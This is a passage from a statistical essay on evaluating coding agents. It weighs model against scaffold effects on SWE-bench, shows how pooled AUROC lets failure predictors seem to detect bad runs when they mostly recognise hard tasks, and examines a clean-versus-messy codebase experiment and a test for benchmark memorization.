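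The contrast arises partly because a range over six models will usually exceed a gap between two scaffolds. Comparing the published rates in pairs is fairer. Two models differ by 21 points on average in SWE-agent and by 15 in OpenHands, while the table's six pairs of agents that share a model differ by 9 points on average. The model still matters more than the scaffold in this sample, by a factor of about two.

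The evidence that the gap is shrinking is weaker. The 3.8-point figure leaves out a third scaffold, EPAM-AI, which resolved 76.8% with Claude 4 Sonnet and widens the range to 10.2 points. The 0.9-point figure compares OpenHands with Sonar, while the two earlier figures compare OpenHands with SWE-agent. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared more scaffolds in *Coding Agents Have Converged* and found a range of 29.8 points across nine scaffolds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19.8 points across eight for Claude 4 Sonnet.

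Large gaps have also persisted with newer models. In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) ran five agents on all 500 tasks with the same prompt. GPT-5.4 resolved 78.4% in the Codex scaffold and 64.2% in OpenCode, a gap of 14.2 points. For Claude Opus 4.6, the gap between Claude Code and OpenCode was 6 points. The three models they ran in OpenCode differed by at most 7.4 points, so a team using GPT-5.4 in OpenCode would have gained more by switching to Codex than by switching to either of the other models. Codex and Claude Code come from the developers of the models they ran, which may give them an advantage over a general-purpose scaffold.

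Even a well-controlled comparison of two scaffolds doesn't show which component caused a difference in results, since the scaffolds can differ in their tools, their action loop and how they shorten a long history. *Inside the Scaffold* suggests varying one of these at a time while keeping the model fixed.

### Agreement and the gap in resolve rates

Mehtiyev and Assunção's other argument for the model is based on agreement, the share of tasks on which two agents both succeed or both fail. Agents that used the same model in different scaffolds agreed on 71% of tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 85% to 88% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 93% with Claude Opus 4.5. Agents that used different models in the same scaffold agreed on 47% to 85% of tasks in SWE-agent and 66% to 88% in OpenHands.

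But a large difference in resolve rates forces agreement down. Let b be the share of tasks that only agent A solves and c the share that only agent B solves. As in McNemar's test, their resolve rates then differ by p_A − p_B = b − c. The agents disagree on b + c of the tasks, which can't be less than the difference between b and c, so

agreement = 1 − (b + c) ≤ 1 − |p_A − p_B|

The table shows this limit for four pairs. Mehtiyev and Assunção report only the lowest and highest agreement for each scaffold, but agreement for the pair with the widest gap must lie between the scaffold's lowest figure and that pair's limit.

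| Pair | Resolve rates | Highest possible agreement | Observed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet and with Claude 3 Opus | 66.6%, 15.1% | 48.5% | 47% to 48.5% |
| OpenHands with Claude Opus 4.5 and with Devstral Small | 78.3%, 46.8% | 68.5% | 66% to 68.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet in OpenHands and in SWE-agent | 53.0%, 33.6% | 80.6% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 in Sonar and in OpenHands | 79.2%, 78.3% | 99.1% | 93% |

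The two pairs with different models agree almost as often as their resolve rates allow. Their agreement is low mostly because one model resolves many more tasks than the other, so it provides little evidence that different models succeed on different kinds of task.

Liu and colleagues found that, among the 16 strongest agents on the leaderboard, the better agent in a pair typically solved 93.5% of the tasks that the weaker one solved. The figure would be 77.4% if successes fell on random tasks. This overlap explains why agreement follows the gap in resolve rates so closely. If the better agent solves every task that the weaker one solves, the share of tasks on which they disagree is exactly that gap.

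Correcting for chance doesn't remove the problem. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compared the errors of image classifiers and people with Cohen's κ:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the SWE-agent pair in the table, chance agreement is 0.666 × 0.151 + 0.334 × 0.849 = 38.4%. The gap between the two accuracies limits observed agreement to at most 48.5%, so κ can't exceed 0.16. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) advises that κ is straightforward to interpret only when the two accuracies are well matched.

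Agents can be matched by setting a caliper on the resolve rate, which is the largest difference allowed between the two agents in a pair. GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet differ by 1.4 points in OpenHands, so their agreement could reasonably be compared with the agreement between two scaffolds running Claude 4 Sonnet. The published ranges suggest that the difference between these two figures may be small. The highest agreement between any two models in OpenHands is 88% of tasks, which is also the highest between any two scaffolds running Claude 4 Sonnet.

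### The 166 leaderboard runs

Bulut analyzed 166 runs from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, with 83,000 results, in a single statistical model. It extends the Rasch model by splitting an agent's ability into three parts:

ability = model effect + scaffold effect + pair effect

The pair effect is whatever the model and scaffold effects don't explain, such as the benefit of a scaffold that suits one model especially well. Bulut then estimated how much of the variance in ability each effect accounts for, and repeated the analysis on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 terminal tasks.

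| Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 crossed runs | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 98 crossed runs | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The first row is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold. If a team submits one model in its own scaffold and scores well, we can't tell from the results whether the model or the scaffold was responsible. The crossed runs are those left after repeatedly removing models that appear in only one scaffold and scaffolds that appear with only one model. On SWE-bench Verified, this leaves 10 models and 10 scaffolds, too few to estimate their shares of the variance precisely. The 95% intervals run from 54% to 93% for the model and from 2% to 39% for the scaffold. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is better crossed, and its results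 make it more credible that the model accounts for most of the variance.

A scaffold share of 14% of the variance can still matter a great deal in practice, because variance is a squared quantity. In the crossed SWE-bench runs, the standard deviation of the scaffold effect is √0.85 = 0.92 on the log-odds scale. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving a task, a scaffold one standard deviation better raises that chance to 72%, while a model one standard deviation better raises it to 91%. The shares also depend on which models are in the sample. This leaderboard covers submissions from 2023 to 2026, so its models differ far more than those a team would choose between today.

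Earlier studies disagree about the pair effect. Ge and colleagues leave it out and add a model ability to a scaffold ability. Liu and colleagues tested nine cases in which two models had run in the same two scaffolds, and in six the gap between the scaffolds differed significantly between the models. In Bulut's crossed runs, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result in EPAM's scaffold (53%), but GPT-4o resolved only 26% there, compared with 38% to 39% in two other scaffolds. Bulut also rejects a purely additive formula but finds that it predicts well. For Terminal-Bench 2.0 runs that combined a known model with a known scaffold, its predictions missed the resolve rate by 4.1 percentage points on average.

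Some of the pair effect is noise. EPAM submitted its scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times, and Liu and colleagues report that these submissions solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. Faulty records can distort the pair effect much more. Bulut excluded two runs whose task-level files contradicted their reported scores, and including them would have raised the pair variance from 0.29 to 1.67.

None of these shares is a causal effect, because teams choose their models and scaffolds together. A team with a strong model may also put more work into its scaffold.

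### Aligning a failed run with a successful one

A table of results shows that one agent failed where another succeeded, but not where their runs diverged. Shu and colleagues built a tool, TraceProbe, to find those places. It classifies each step as one of nine types of action, such as reading a file or running a command, and records the action's target and outcome. It then finds the longest sequence of compatible actions that occurs in the same order in both runs. The runs diverge in the stretches outside that sequence.

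Comparing only the files that agents use is too coarse. When Shu and colleagues paired failed runs with successful ones across Codex and OpenCode, both running GPT-5.4, 95% of the pairs differed in the files searched, read or edited. But the figure was still 93% when they compared the same two agents without restricting the comparison to failures. Most of this divergence therefore reflects how the scaffolds work, which a researcher couldn't tell without the baseline figure.

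Shu and colleagues also located the function that encloses each edit in the reference patch and checked whether the failed run had reached the same region as the successful one. Some failed runs never get to the right file, some find the file but miss the function, and others reach the function but make the wrong edit. Where the runs diverged at this level, the first divergence came a median of about 20 steps before the end of the failed run.

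| Agents compared | Failed runs that diverged in function |
|---|---|
| Claude Code and OpenCode, both with Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.4% |
| Codex and OpenCode, both with GPT-5.4 | 42.6% |
| Three pairs of models, all in OpenCode | 17.0% to 20.0% |

Failed runs missed the right function more often when the two agents differed in scaffold than when they differed in model, which is evidence against the view that scaffolds hardly affect behavior. However, the two comparisons involve different sets of failed tasks, and the agents in each may still differ in ability. A divergence gives a developer a place to start reading, but showing that it caused the failure would require an experiment that sends the agent to the right function.

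### Six pairs of reasoning and baseline models

Choosing closely related models reduces the differences between paired models. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) compared six reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of reasoning before answering, with ordinary models from the same families. Two of the six were compared with the same ordinary model. The models worked without a scaffold on 500 programming problems, 500 mathematics problems and 500 logic puzzles. The researchers estimated each problem's difficulty by fitting a Rasch model to the results of 32 models.

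They wanted to know whether a model's internal computation changes on harder problems or just goes on for longer. As a model writes, each token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers inside the model, and successive states trace a path. Gjølbye and colleagues measured how direct this path is:

directness = distance from start to end / total length of the path

On programming problems, the reasoning models took less direct paths when the problems were harder, with a median rank correlation of −0.73 between difficulty and directness. But longer paths tend to be less direct simply because they have more steps. A random walk of 100 equal steps typically ends about 10 step lengths from its start, for a directness of 0.1, while one of 400 steps ends about 20 step lengths away, for a directness of 0.05. Harder problems lead to longer answers, so directness would fall even if the model worked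 in the same way.

To remove this effect, the researchers regressed directness on the logarithm of answer length for each model and used the residuals.

| Median correlation with difficulty after correction | Reasoning models | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Logic puzzles | +0.26 | +0.24 |

The two groups differ clearly only on programming. On the logic puzzles, the ordinary models show nearly the same correlation as the reasoning-trained models. Without this baseline, the puzzle results would have looked like further evidence that reasoning training has an effect.

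The studied models are among the 32 used to estimate difficulty, which risks circularity because the difficulty score then contains the outcome. The risk is small here, because dropping any one model left the difficulty ranking almost unchanged. The choice of length correction is a more serious weakness. The gap on programming problems remained under all three alternatives that Gjølbye and colleagues tried, though its size varied. However, when they compared problems within bands of similar length, the models' corrected correlations had a rank correlation of −0.62 with those from the main method. Models with a strong link between difficulty and directness under one correction tended to have a weak one under the other, so the corrected figure for any single model isn't reliable.

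## Comparing repeated runs of one agent on one task

Even closely related models usually differ in ability. Running one agent several times on the same task controls for ability as well as task difficulty. If one run succeeds and another fails, the difference in outcome arose during the runs or from an unreliable test. Such runs are the most closely matched pairs for studying signals within a run.

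Bjarnason and colleagues describe such a pair. The task was to let programmers loop directly over the pages of a Django paginator. They ran Qwen3-32B at temperature 0, which should make a model's output exactly repeatable, but in practice rounding and the way servers batch requests cause differences. The two runs were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one run searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. The other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

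Contested tasks like this one are common. In the same study, DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five runs but only 15.5% in all five, so 37.4% of tasks had both successes and failures.

### What AUROC counts

Researchers have used repeated runs mostly to evaluate failure predictors, which assign a risk score to a run in progress. The usual measure is again the AUROC, which here is the probability that a failed run has a higher risk score than a successful one, with ties counting as half.

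Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, show what this number can hide. One agent attempted two Django tasks ten times each. It solved the easy one nine times and the hard one once. Suppose a predictor ignores the runs and gives every run its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9. The 10 failures and 10 successes form 100 pairs:

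| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Credit for correct ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |
| Easy task | Easy task | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 (all ties) |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 (all ties) |

The AUROC is 90/100 = 0.90. Within either task it is 0.50, because the predictor can't tell one run from another.

The same bookkeeping works for any number of tasks. Call one agent on one task a unit, and let w be the share of failed–successful pairs in which both runs come from the same unit. Then

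pooled AUROC = w × within-unit AUROC + (1 − w) × cross-unit AUROC

w = Σ FᵤSᵤ / (Σ Fᵤ × Σ Sᵤ)

where Fᵤ and Sᵤ are the numbers of failed and successful runs in unit u. In the example w is 18/100, and 0.18 × 0.50 + 0.82 × (81/82) = 0.90.

With more tasks, w shrinks quickly. A benchmark with 250 copies of each Django task would have 6.25 million pairs, of which 4,500 (0.07%) would come from the same unit. The pooled figure would hardly change whether a predictor ranked all 4,500 correctly or all of them wrongly.

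If each agent attempts each task only once, w is zero, and the results cannot show whether a particular run failed because of bad luck. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) studied such data from seven models that each attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified once. Of the failed–successful pairs, 99.66% compared different tasks, and the rest compared different models on the same task. Scoring each run by how many outside models had failed its task gave an AUROC of 0.92, while predictors based on the content of the runs reached about 0.62.

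### Predictors that mostly recognize hard tasks

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used four public collections of repeated runs. The first has 80,036 runs by three Llama models in SWE-agent, the second has 67,074 runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B in OpenHands, and the third has 6,834 runs by 17 models in ten domains. The fourth has ten runs by each of two smaller open models on 500 SWE-bench tasks. Between 22% and 41% of the units were contested, depending on the collection and model. More than 99.93% of the pairs used to compute a pooled AUROC contained runs from different units.

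The table gives their results for two of the collections. The difficulty oracle is a predictor that uses only the unit's failure rate. The other predictors use the first few turns of each run.

| Runs | Predictor | Pooled AUROC | Within-unit AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Llama models | Difficulty oracle | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| | First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| | First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
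| | First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | Difficulty oracle | 0.974 | 0.500 |
| | First 2 to 20 turns | 0.660 to 0.672 | 0.494 to 0.501 |

The predictor had learned nothing detectable about failing OpenHands runs, though a researcher who saw only the pooled column would conclude otherwise.

Predictors from other teams did no better. The monitor in *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reduces a run to moves between a small number of states. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt it and got a pooled AUROC of 0.806 on complete SWE-agent runs, close to the published 0.799. After one turn, its within-unit AUROC was 0.507. Another released monitor, EarlyEval, had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything, which is possible only by detecting hard tasks. After one step, its within-unit AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.52.

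They also found a leak in the original test of the Automata monitor. The test stopped each run at a fraction of its length, such as 25%. That point can't be located until the run has ended, so the number of turns before it reveals the final length. The rebuilt monitor had an AUROC of 0.63 at the 25% mark, compared with 0.57 at a fixed turn where it had seen about as much of the run. Final length alone gave an AUROC of 0.61.

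For a single agent, failed runs are longer than successful ones, but Mehtiyev and Assunção found the reverse when comparing different agents on the same task. With both agent and task fixed, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that the amount of text produced by a given early turn predicted failure barely better than chance (AUROC 0.502 to 0.503). This result doesn't show whether failed runs end up longer than successful ones when agent and task are fixed.

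Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, found the same confusion in reasoning traces, the text a model writes while solving a problem. Several teams had trained probes (simple classifiers that read a model's hidden states) to predict whether the answer would be right, and reported AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.95. Bulut took 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and scored each by how often the other attempts at the same problem succeeded, without using its text. These scores gave an AUROC of 0.873.

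Bulut then rebuilt one of these probes on public data with 256 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems. The probe's AUROC four tokens into the trace was 0.849 when pooled across problems, but 0.496 within the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures.

The early tokens do carry information on some problems. When Bulut trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems, three showed a strong signal, with AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.92. On two of those three problems, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model had answered without reasoning first. But the three problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures.

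Bulut also warns against scoring a run by the failure rate of the unit's *other* runs, which an analyst might do to avoid using the run's own outcome. On the easy Django task, one of ten runs failed. That run scores 0 because the other nine all succeeded, while each successful run scores 1/9 because one of its other nine failed. Every failed run in a unit therefore looks safer than every successful one, and the within-unit AUROC is exactly 0. This result comes from the arithmetic of the scoring method, and the correct reference for "no information about the run" is still 0.5.

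### Signs that appear late in a run

Runs of the same unit that end differently become easier to tell apart as they progress. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied 63,657 SWE-agent runs and found that the within-unit AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. All the runs lasted at least ten turns, so the same runs were compared at every point.

Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, tracked the rise by tokens, using 147,002 runs from four combinations of model and scaffold. Outcomes clustered strongly by task, with an intraclass correlation (here roughly the share of variance that lies between tasks) of 0.71 to 0.82. Tasks that were hard in one scaffold also tended to be hard in another. Across 7,102 tasks that Qwen3.5 attempted in both SWE-agent and OpenHands, its success rates in the two scaffolds had a rank correlation of 0.67.

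In their largest collection, the within-task AUROC rose as follows:

| Tokens so far | Within-task AUROC | Runs still active |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | about 0.50 | nearly all |
| 30,000 | 0.52 | 93% |
| 40,000 | 0.54 | 69% |
| 60,000 | 0.56 | 23% |

The last row mixes two things, since the runs that survive to 60,000 tokens are a selected group.

Within the first 20,000 tokens, about 88% of the active runs had already executed a test, and a third had edited code. Srinivasan and colleagues also trained a small language model on matched pairs, each with one success and one failure on the same task, to try to force it to learn from the runs. Its AUROC on new tasks was 0.50, with an interval from 0.48 to 0.51. Even at the end of a run, the share of the reference patch's hunks that the agent's edits overlapped was only a modest predictor, with an AUROC of 0.62.

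AUROC also rises late in the run for agents that search the web for answers. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five models state their confidence at every step of research tasks, with eight runs per task. Halfway through, none of the uncertainty measures they tried had an average AUROC above 0.60, but confidence stated at the last step reached an AUROC of 0.85. They suggest that agents repeatedly switch lines of search, so early confidence often refers to one that the agent later drops.

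Those averages pool different tasks. As a check, Li and colleagues took one model's runs on one benchmark and grouped the tasks by how many of the eight runs succeeded. They compared the AUROC of stated confidence just before the agent's last change of direction with the AUROC five steps after that change.

| Successes in eight runs | Before the last change | Five steps after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0.490 | 0.742 |
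| 3 to 5 | 0.539 | 0.821 |
| 6 to 8 | 0.567 | 0.766 |

The rise appears in every group, so differences in difficulty between the groups can't explain it. But each group contains many units, and a task that the agent never solved is in the same group as one it solved twice. Confidence could still reflect the difference in difficulty between those two tasks. An operator also couldn't use the later figures directly, because nobody knows during a run which change of direction will be the last.

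Each of the four studies found that a high pooled AUROC is weak evidence about individual runs, or that early signals are poor and later ones better. Three of them measured this within single tasks or problems. The studies are not fully independent, because Esfandyaridoulabi's and Srinivasan's use the same 67,074 OpenHands runs and share an author, Wesley Assunção. Bulut's result is the most useful confirmation because Bulut worked alone, with different models and data.

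Early signals may not be poor everywhere. On command-line tasks, Li and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 at the halfway point, though these were also pooled across tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that weaker models fail more predictably. Across their 17 models, ability and within-unit AUROC had a rank correlation of −0.66. The weakest model had a within-unit AUROC of 0.832, while the two strongest had 0.444 and 0.490. The ordering among individual models is uncertain because the collection has only 1,000 within-unit pairs, or about 59 per model, which puts the standard error for a typical model near 0.08.

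### Stopping a run or choosing a task

To find out how good a monitor would have to be, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget. A policy picks a task, draws one of that task's recorded runs at random, and subtracts the run's tokens from the budget. The score is the number of different tasks solved before the budget runs out.

Choosing tasks well made a large difference. With 2 million tokens, taking the 500 tasks in turn solved 53. Ranking them by how often *another* model had solved them, relative to their token cost, solved 167. Perfect knowledge of the success rates would have solved 173. (All the policies that considered cost used each task's true average, which a real system wouldn't have for a new task.)

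On a held-out set of 250 tasks, stopping risky runs after five turns did no better than taking the tasks in order. Adding the same early-stopping monitor to a good choice of tasks lowered the total by 0.6 to 4.2 tasks, though every interval included zero.

The researchers then simulated better monitors. Early stopping began to help at a within-unit AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with 5 million. Actual early monitors score 0.50 to 0.55. These thresholds come from one model and one set of tasks. On the OpenHands collection, even a perfect monitor gave no benefit until the budget reached 25 million tokens.

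Srinivasan and colleagues tested a different use, in which the system stops a risky run at 20,000 tokens and starts the same task again. The two attempts shared a limit of 75,000 tokens. For Qwen3.5 in SWE-agent, the solve rate was 1.98 percentage points higher when the system restarted the runs that a predictor scored as risky than when it restarted the same number at random. This seems to contradict a within-task AUROC of 0.50.

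Most of the predictor's gain over random restarts came from choosing which *tasks* to restart, which accounted for 1.75 points. Choosing among runs of the same task accounted for 0.24. The predictor restarted mostly hard tasks, where few runs would have succeeded anyway, while random restarts also interrupted runs that were about to succeed. Neither policy was worth using, because letting every run continue solved 28.7%, compared with 20.7% for the predictor's restarts, and used fewer tokens. Continuing was better on both measures in 216 of the 224 configurations tested.

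A monitor that can't distinguish good runs of a task from bad ones may still lower the cost per solved task. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to stop runs without restarting them. Its AUROC was only 0.56 to 0.62, and because they had one run per task for each agent, they couldn't separate hard tasks from bad runs. Even so, the model cut GPT-5.6 Luna's cost per solved task by 4.5% on SWE-bench Verified and by 24% on part of SWE-bench Pro.

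Their condition for a saving is

g > m + r

where g is the share of the agent's cost that stopping avoids, m is the cost of monitoring as a share of the same total, and r is the share of successful runs that the monitor kills. On SWE-bench Pro the monitor killed 28% of the successes but avoided about 45% of the cost, after paying for itself. A team that needs as many fixes as possible would reject that trade. And if the monitor is mostly recognizing hard tasks, a filter that reads the issue before the run starts could make some of the same saving without paying for the first steps. The earlier results on predicting difficulty from the task alone suggest that such a filter is feasible.

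A pooled predictor can't pick which runs to retry. In the Django example, nine of the ten failures are on the hard task, where a retry succeeds one time in ten. The predictor flags these nine but misses the one failure on the easy task, where a retry would succeed nine times in ten. Shi and Assunção argue that the response should depend on the cause of the failure: retry after a bad run, switch models if the model is weak, and stop or ask a person if the task is hard.

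Outcomes vary enough between runs of the same task that fixing bad runs could improve an agent's results. In a pilot with two Llama models and at least four runs per task, Shi and Assunção attributed 42% of the variation in outcomes to differences between runs, 53% to task difficulty and only 4.6% to particular models suiting particular tasks. For newer models, the clustering in Srinivasan's data implies that differences between runs account for a smaller share, roughly 18% to 29%.

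### Limits of repeated runs

Only tasks on which the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails contribute to the comparison, so the result describes tasks near the limit of that agent's ability. A stronger agent will have a different limit.

Which units count as contested also depends on the number of runs. If the agent's true chance of success is q, the chance of seeing both outcomes in r runs is

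1 − qʳ − (1 − q)ʳ

If an agent passes a task with probability q = 0.9, the chance that the task is contested, with at least one pass and one failure, is 27% with three runs and 65% with ten. Comparisons of the share of contested tasks in two collections must therefore account for any difference in the number of runs per task.

A small number of runs also gives a poor estimate of q. An agent with an even chance of success has a 31% chance of succeeding in at least three of four runs, and a 14% chance of succeeding in at least six of eight. Bulut had 148 partial solutions from which one, two or three of four continuations had succeeded. After four more continuations of each, 55 had at most two successes in eight, 38 had at least six, and 55 had three to five.

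Averaging over pairs also gives some tasks more weight than others. With ten runs, a task with five successes supplies 25 pairs, while a task with one success supplies 9. Srinivasan and colleagues got the same result for their small language model when they counted every contested task equally. The two averages won't always agree, so an analyst should report both.

The most important limit for anyone studying code is that this comparison can only test properties that vary between runs. Tangled structure is the same in all ten attempts at a task, so a predictor based on it scores exactly 0.5 within every unit, even if tangling halves the agent's chance of success. Repeated runs can show whether attempts in which the agent opened tangled files failed more often than the others, because the files it opens differ from run to run. To measure the effect of the tangling itself, a researcher has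 to change the code.

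## Changing the code and keeping the task

Suppose a researcher copies a tangled repository and untangles the copy without changing what the program does. The researcher can then give an agent the same request in both versions and grade both attempts with the same hidden tests, so the comparison needs no proxy for difficulty. The researcher can also observe both outcomes for a task, Y(0) and Y(1), instead of only one.

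If pₜ is the agent's success rate on task t, the estimate over N tasks is

effect = (1/N) × Σ [pₜ(clean) − pₜ(tangled)]

The agent can write a longer patch wherever the tangled code needs one, so the difference between the two versions is the total effect of tangling, including any effect through patch length. The hard part is building two versions of the code that behave the same and differ only in the property under study.

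### Six pairs of clean and messy repositories

The repository pairs mentioned earlier, which behave alike but differ in cleanliness, come from an experiment by Sonar. The company sells SonarQube, which scans source code for violations of quality rules. In *A cleaner codebase results in less token usage*, Schmitt, Sarkar and Trivedi explain how the company built six pairs. The two repositories in each pair contain the same application with the same dependencies and pass the same test suite.

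Agents did the rewriting. For some pairs, a pipeline called Slopify made a clean codebase worse. For the others, a pipeline called Vibeclean took a codebase that had become messy on its own and fixed the problems SonarQube found. Any trace agents leave in the code they edit would therefore be in the messy version of some pairs and the clean version of others, so it can't easily be mistaken for an effect of cleanliness.

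The researchers wrote 33 tasks of three kinds:

- 13 "hotspot" tasks, which run through an especially complicated piece of code
- 14 multi-module tasks, which cross the boundaries between parts of the program
- 6 calibration tasks, on which they expected no difference

Each task description reads like a product manager's request and names no files or functions. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted every task ten times on each side, for a total of 660 runs. The table shows results on the cleaner side relative to the messier side.

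| Tasks | Pass rate | Input tokens | Files read | Returns to edited files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 33 | −0.9 points | −7.1% | +3.2% | −33.8% |
| Hotspot | +0.1 points | +1.8% | +11.2% | −20.2% |
| Multi-module | −2.6 points | −10.7% | −0.6% | −50.8% |
| Calibration | 0.0 points | +3.8% | +2.0% | −75.0% |

The agent passed about 92% of the time on either side. On cleaner code it also produced 8.5% fewer output tokens.

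Treating the six repositories as six observations gives a rough 95% interval of about −5.4 to +3.5 points for the average difference in pass rate. The individual differences range from −6.5 to +5.0 points. For output tokens, the average change is −8.0%, with an interval from −16% to just above zero. The data are therefore compatible with a modest effect on success in either direction, and a reduction in output tokens is likely but not certain.

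The drop in returns to edited files is more consistent, appearing in all six pairs and ranging from 7% to 69%. If cleanliness made no difference, the probability of all six pairs changing in the same direction would be 2/2⁶, or 0.03. That is decent evidence if the measure was chosen in advance, but weaker if it was singled out as the most striking of ten.

### Where the token saving comes from

The percentages compare total tokens on the two sides, so each task counts in proportion to the tokens it uses. Most of the reduction comes from the multi-module tasks. Of the 27 non-calibration tasks, the agent used fewer input tokens on the cleaner side in 16 and more in 11, a split that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.44 on a sign test). The median reduction was 4.5%, and individual tasks ranged from a 47% reduction to a 44% increase.

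Some of that spread is noise between runs. Across ten runs of the same task on the same side, the highest input token count was typically 2.5 times the lowest. But results on two of the tasks suggest that the kind of cleanup matters too.

In one task, the agent must add an annotation to the output of BCEL, a library for working with compiled Java programs. The messy version has two methods, each with a switch statement several hundred lines long. The cleaned version replaces each method with a short dispatcher and about ten named helpers, so the agent can find the right place with a text search. Input tokens fell by 35%, although one of the two files stayed about the same length and the other grew. This is only one task, but it suggests that better structure can save tokens even when files don't get shorter. The observational data of Gullstrand Heander and colleagues couldn't separate the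 effect of structure from that of file length.

The other task adds a limit on active jobs to a job-management system called Genie. The pipeline put helpers around Genie's complicated launch logic but left that logic in place. The agent had more code to look through and no easier way to find the right part, and it used 8% more input tokens on the "cleaner" side.

The company's own summary is more favorable than these results. Schmitt and colleagues write that in every pair, the cleaner side was less expensive and the agent reached its first edit sooner there. In the detailed results, the agent used slightly more of both input and output tokens on the cleaner side in two pairs, and in two pairs it exchanged more messages before its first edit on that side.

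### What the calibration tasks can detect

Calibration tasks are a negative control. If the cleaner repositories were easier to work in for an unrelated reason, such as a faster build or a better README, the agent should also do better on the calibration tasks in those repositories.

The pass rate was the same, and the agent used 3.8% more input tokens on the cleaner side. The 75% drop in returns to edited files comes from just three extra reads on a single task. The agent also edited 12% more lines on the cleaner side, which shows how much results from six tasks can vary.

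So there is no sign that the saving came from a general advantage of the cleaner repositories. But the control is weak, because a 3.8% difference on tasks that should show none is about half the size of the main result, and six tasks are too few to reliably reveal a bias of a few percent. More calibration tasks would have been a better use of runs than a tenth repetition of the other tasks.

### Flaws that would inflate or hide an effect

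Several features of the design could have moved the results, though not all in the same direction.

| Feature of the design | Likely consequence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks run through the worst code | Larger effect than in ordinary work | Many everyday requests never touch the mess |
| Agents did the cleaning | Inflated effect | Agents may write code that suits agents |
| Sonar chose the repositories and tasks | Inflated effect | The choices could favor its product |
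| Slopify deleted comments along with good structure | Hidden saving | Shorter files take fewer tokens to read |
| Some cleanups left the complicated logic in place | Hidden effect | The twins differ less than their labels suggest |
| The researchers dropped outlying runs separately on each side | Probably a hidden saving | If messy code sends runs out of control, the filter removes them |
| The agent nearly always passes | Hidden effect on success | Clean code can add at most about 8 points |
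| Hidden tests check only the requested change | Hidden effect on success | The agent may break something else unnoticed |

The researchers tested whether differences in comments affected the results by evening out the comments in four pairs and running the tasks again, five times per side. In one pair, the cleaner side originally had 8,205 more comment lines because Slopify had stripped long explanations from the messy side. With the comments evened out, the cleaner side went from using 1.2% more input tokens than the messy side to using 18.0% fewer. Part of this change came from cutting comments on the cleaner side, but the saving was still 13.0% after adjusting for the length of the files the agent read. In the two pairs that already had similar numbers of comments, the results changed little.

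This result suggests that unequal comments hid some of the saving. The researchers don't claim that much, because evening out the comments took many manual decisions and the runs are noisy. I think their caution is right, but the result still counts against the suspicion that differences in comments caused the whole effect.

The result also comes from one model in one scaffold, on Python and Java code. The researchers tried the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and found its runs too noisy to measure token use clearly. We don't know whether a stronger model would save more tokens or fewer.

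On the conflict of interest, Schmitt and colleagues state that theirs is "not a third-party study". The company also published results that don't support its case, including the flat pass rate and the tasks on which clean code cost more. An independent team could settle the matter fairly cheaply by writing new tasks for the existing public pairs.

### Testing for memorization by rewriting the repository

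Researchers can use the same method to study a different signal, the model's familiarity with the code from training.

An earlier approach compared benchmarks. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models only an issue's text and the repository's name, and asked which file needed to change. The models named a correct file for 60% to 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 50% to 68% of newer tasks from three of the same projects. No model got above 53% on tasks from pandas and PyTorch, which are also very popular.

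Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had memorized both particular tasks and particular repositories. But the tasks they compare are different, so difficulty could also explain the results. They check for this only by comparing the number of files and the length of the issues. The screening for SWE-bench Verified removed vague issues, and a clear description makes the faulty file easier to guess. The order of the results stayed the same when they dropped issues that mention a file path, so those mentions don't explain it, but clearer descriptions still could.

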